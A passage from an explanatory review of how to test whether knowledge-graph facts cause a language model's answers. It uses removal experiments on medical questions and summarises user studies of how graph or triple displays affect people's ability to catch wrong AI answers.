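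One question asked how to classify a baby whose lungs are underdeveloped because of too little amniotic fluid, caused by missing kidneys. Doctors call this a sequence, because one problem leads to the next. With the full path, the system wrongly chose "an association". The results of three removals were:

| Removed from the path | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An association |
| The entity "persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn" | A sequence |
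| The relation "has risk factor" | A sequence |
| The whole triple containing both | An association |

The system's explanation identified pulmonary hypertension as the most important condition for answering the question. The condition did have an influence, but removing it corrected the answer. An explanation of what caused an answer is therefore not a reason to believe the answer. Oddly, removing one part of the triple changed the answer, while removing the whole triple did not. Incomplete triples may themselves affect a model's output, so a removal test should take out whole facts.

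For 57 of 128 questions from one medical exam, removing whole triples had the greatest effect. Removing entities had the greatest effect for 41, and removing relations for 30. These counts rank the three methods but don't show how often a removal changed the answer.

*XGRAG* (2026) describes a similar method for longer answers, which scores each part of the graph by how much removing or altering it changes the answer's meaning. For a decision, counting how often the choice changes is safer, for the same reason that similarity scores were a poor measure in the pizza experiment.

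The clearest evidence that a graph's content affects a model's answers comes from swapping the whole graph. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) used diagrams of which variables could cause which. The researchers selected 192 yes-or-no problems in which a different diagram would reverse the correct answer, then swapped the diagrams. In 173 cases (90%), the model changed its answer to the one that was correct for the new diagram. However, the test used causal puzzles rather than a store of familiar facts, and because the whole diagram was replaced, the result does not show which link changed the answer.

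A developer could test the ibuprofen citation by deleting the triple identifying ibuprofen as an NSAID and asking again under the strict prompt. If the model still answers "no", the triple wasn't necessary, though it may have contributed to the original answer, because another triple could supply the same information. The developer should also delete an irrelevant triple as a control and repeat each version several times, since answers can vary by chance. Replacing "ibuprofen" with an invented drug name throughout the prompt would remove most of the model's ability to answer from memory.

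When a database computes the answer, much of this testing is unnecessary. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) sorts answers into those that come entirely from running a query, those that need the model to finish the reasoning, and those that come from the model's memory. In the first group, the triples that matched the query cause the result by construction, though a reader still has to check that the query represents the question correctly.

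### Whether people judge answers better

Evidence helps only if people use it to tell good answers from bad ones. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) watched 14 practitioners use LinkQ, a tool that uses a language model to write knowledge graph queries. LinkQ displays each query as a diagram and lists the entities and relations in it. The researchers warned the participants that some answers would be wrong and included questions that the tool tended to get wrong.

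Participants still trusted the system too much. Four of the 14 accepted answers without checking them. Those who knew graphs well did inspect the diagrams, but if a query looked the way they expected, they tended to believe the result even when it was wrong. Others, who couldn't read the query language, ran queries without looking at them. The study had no group without the diagrams, so it can't show whether the diagrams increased trust.

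A plain list of triples caused similar problems in Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), *VArify*. Five graduate students checked a chatbot's answers about food and disease against a table of the triples it had retrieved. The researchers had planted errors, such as swapping the meanings of positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases. Participants usually read the answer first and then searched the table for matching words. One stopped after verifying "a couple of strings of information". Some also mistook repetition of an entity for a sign of importance. Participants had trouble following a path whose triples were in different rows, and the warfarin answer requires following such a path.

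The best controlled evidence comes from *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 204 people to see a model's reasoning as a graph or as text with headings and bullet points. GPT-5.4 wrote both versions from the same argument, so only the presentation differed. In the graph, arrows showed which statements supported or opposed others, and most boxes contained a short subject–predicate–object phrase. For each of 15 questions, participants gave an answer, saw the reasoning, and could then change their answer. The reasoning led to a wrong answer on five of the questions.

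On word-based logic puzzles, people who saw the graph followed the wrong reasoning 14 percentage points less often and corrected errors 13 points more often. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. On visual pattern puzzles, people who saw the graph corrected errors 23 points less often.

People were less satisfied with the graph on the word puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfied with it on the visual ones, where it hurt. A hospital that chose a display based on staff preference could therefore pick the worse one.

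A prescription decision is closer to the word puzzles, but the result may not apply to it. The graphs showed steps in an argument, not facts from a knowledge graph, and the participants were members of the public. The benefit on word puzzles also appeared mainly among people who said they enjoy thinking hard. Across both kinds of puzzle, the graph made these people more likely to reject correct reasoning as well as wrong reasoning. A pharmacist affected in the same way might reject a sound warning about ibuprofen.

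In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers edited scholarly text with an interface that matched each claim in a model's answer to evidence in the source papers. They trusted the answers less than they did with an ordinary interface. This shows better judgement only if they lost trust mainly in the wrong answers.

A test of whether explanations help clinicians judge a model's answers needs enough wrong answers to distinguish careful judgment from automatic agreement. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* used graph paths to explain the predictions of a model that matches drugs to diseases and is not a language model. Twelve clinicians, researchers and pharmacists judged 16 predictions. Twelve of the predictions were accurate, so someone who agreed with all of them would have been right 75% of the time without reading the paths.

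In response to their first study, Lee and colleagues built an interface that shows a summary of the evidence and hides the answer until the user ticks a box to confirm they have checked the evidence. Users can also open the source sentence behind each triple. In the paper's worked example, the graph lists pineapple as containing ozone, but the source only mentions pineapple "treated with ozone". An answer based on that triple could meet all three conditions for a citation and still be false.

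Six people with food science experience tried the interface. They traced some errors back to their source, but there was no comparison group to show whether they would have traced fewer with the table. They could not detect missing information unless they already knew it.
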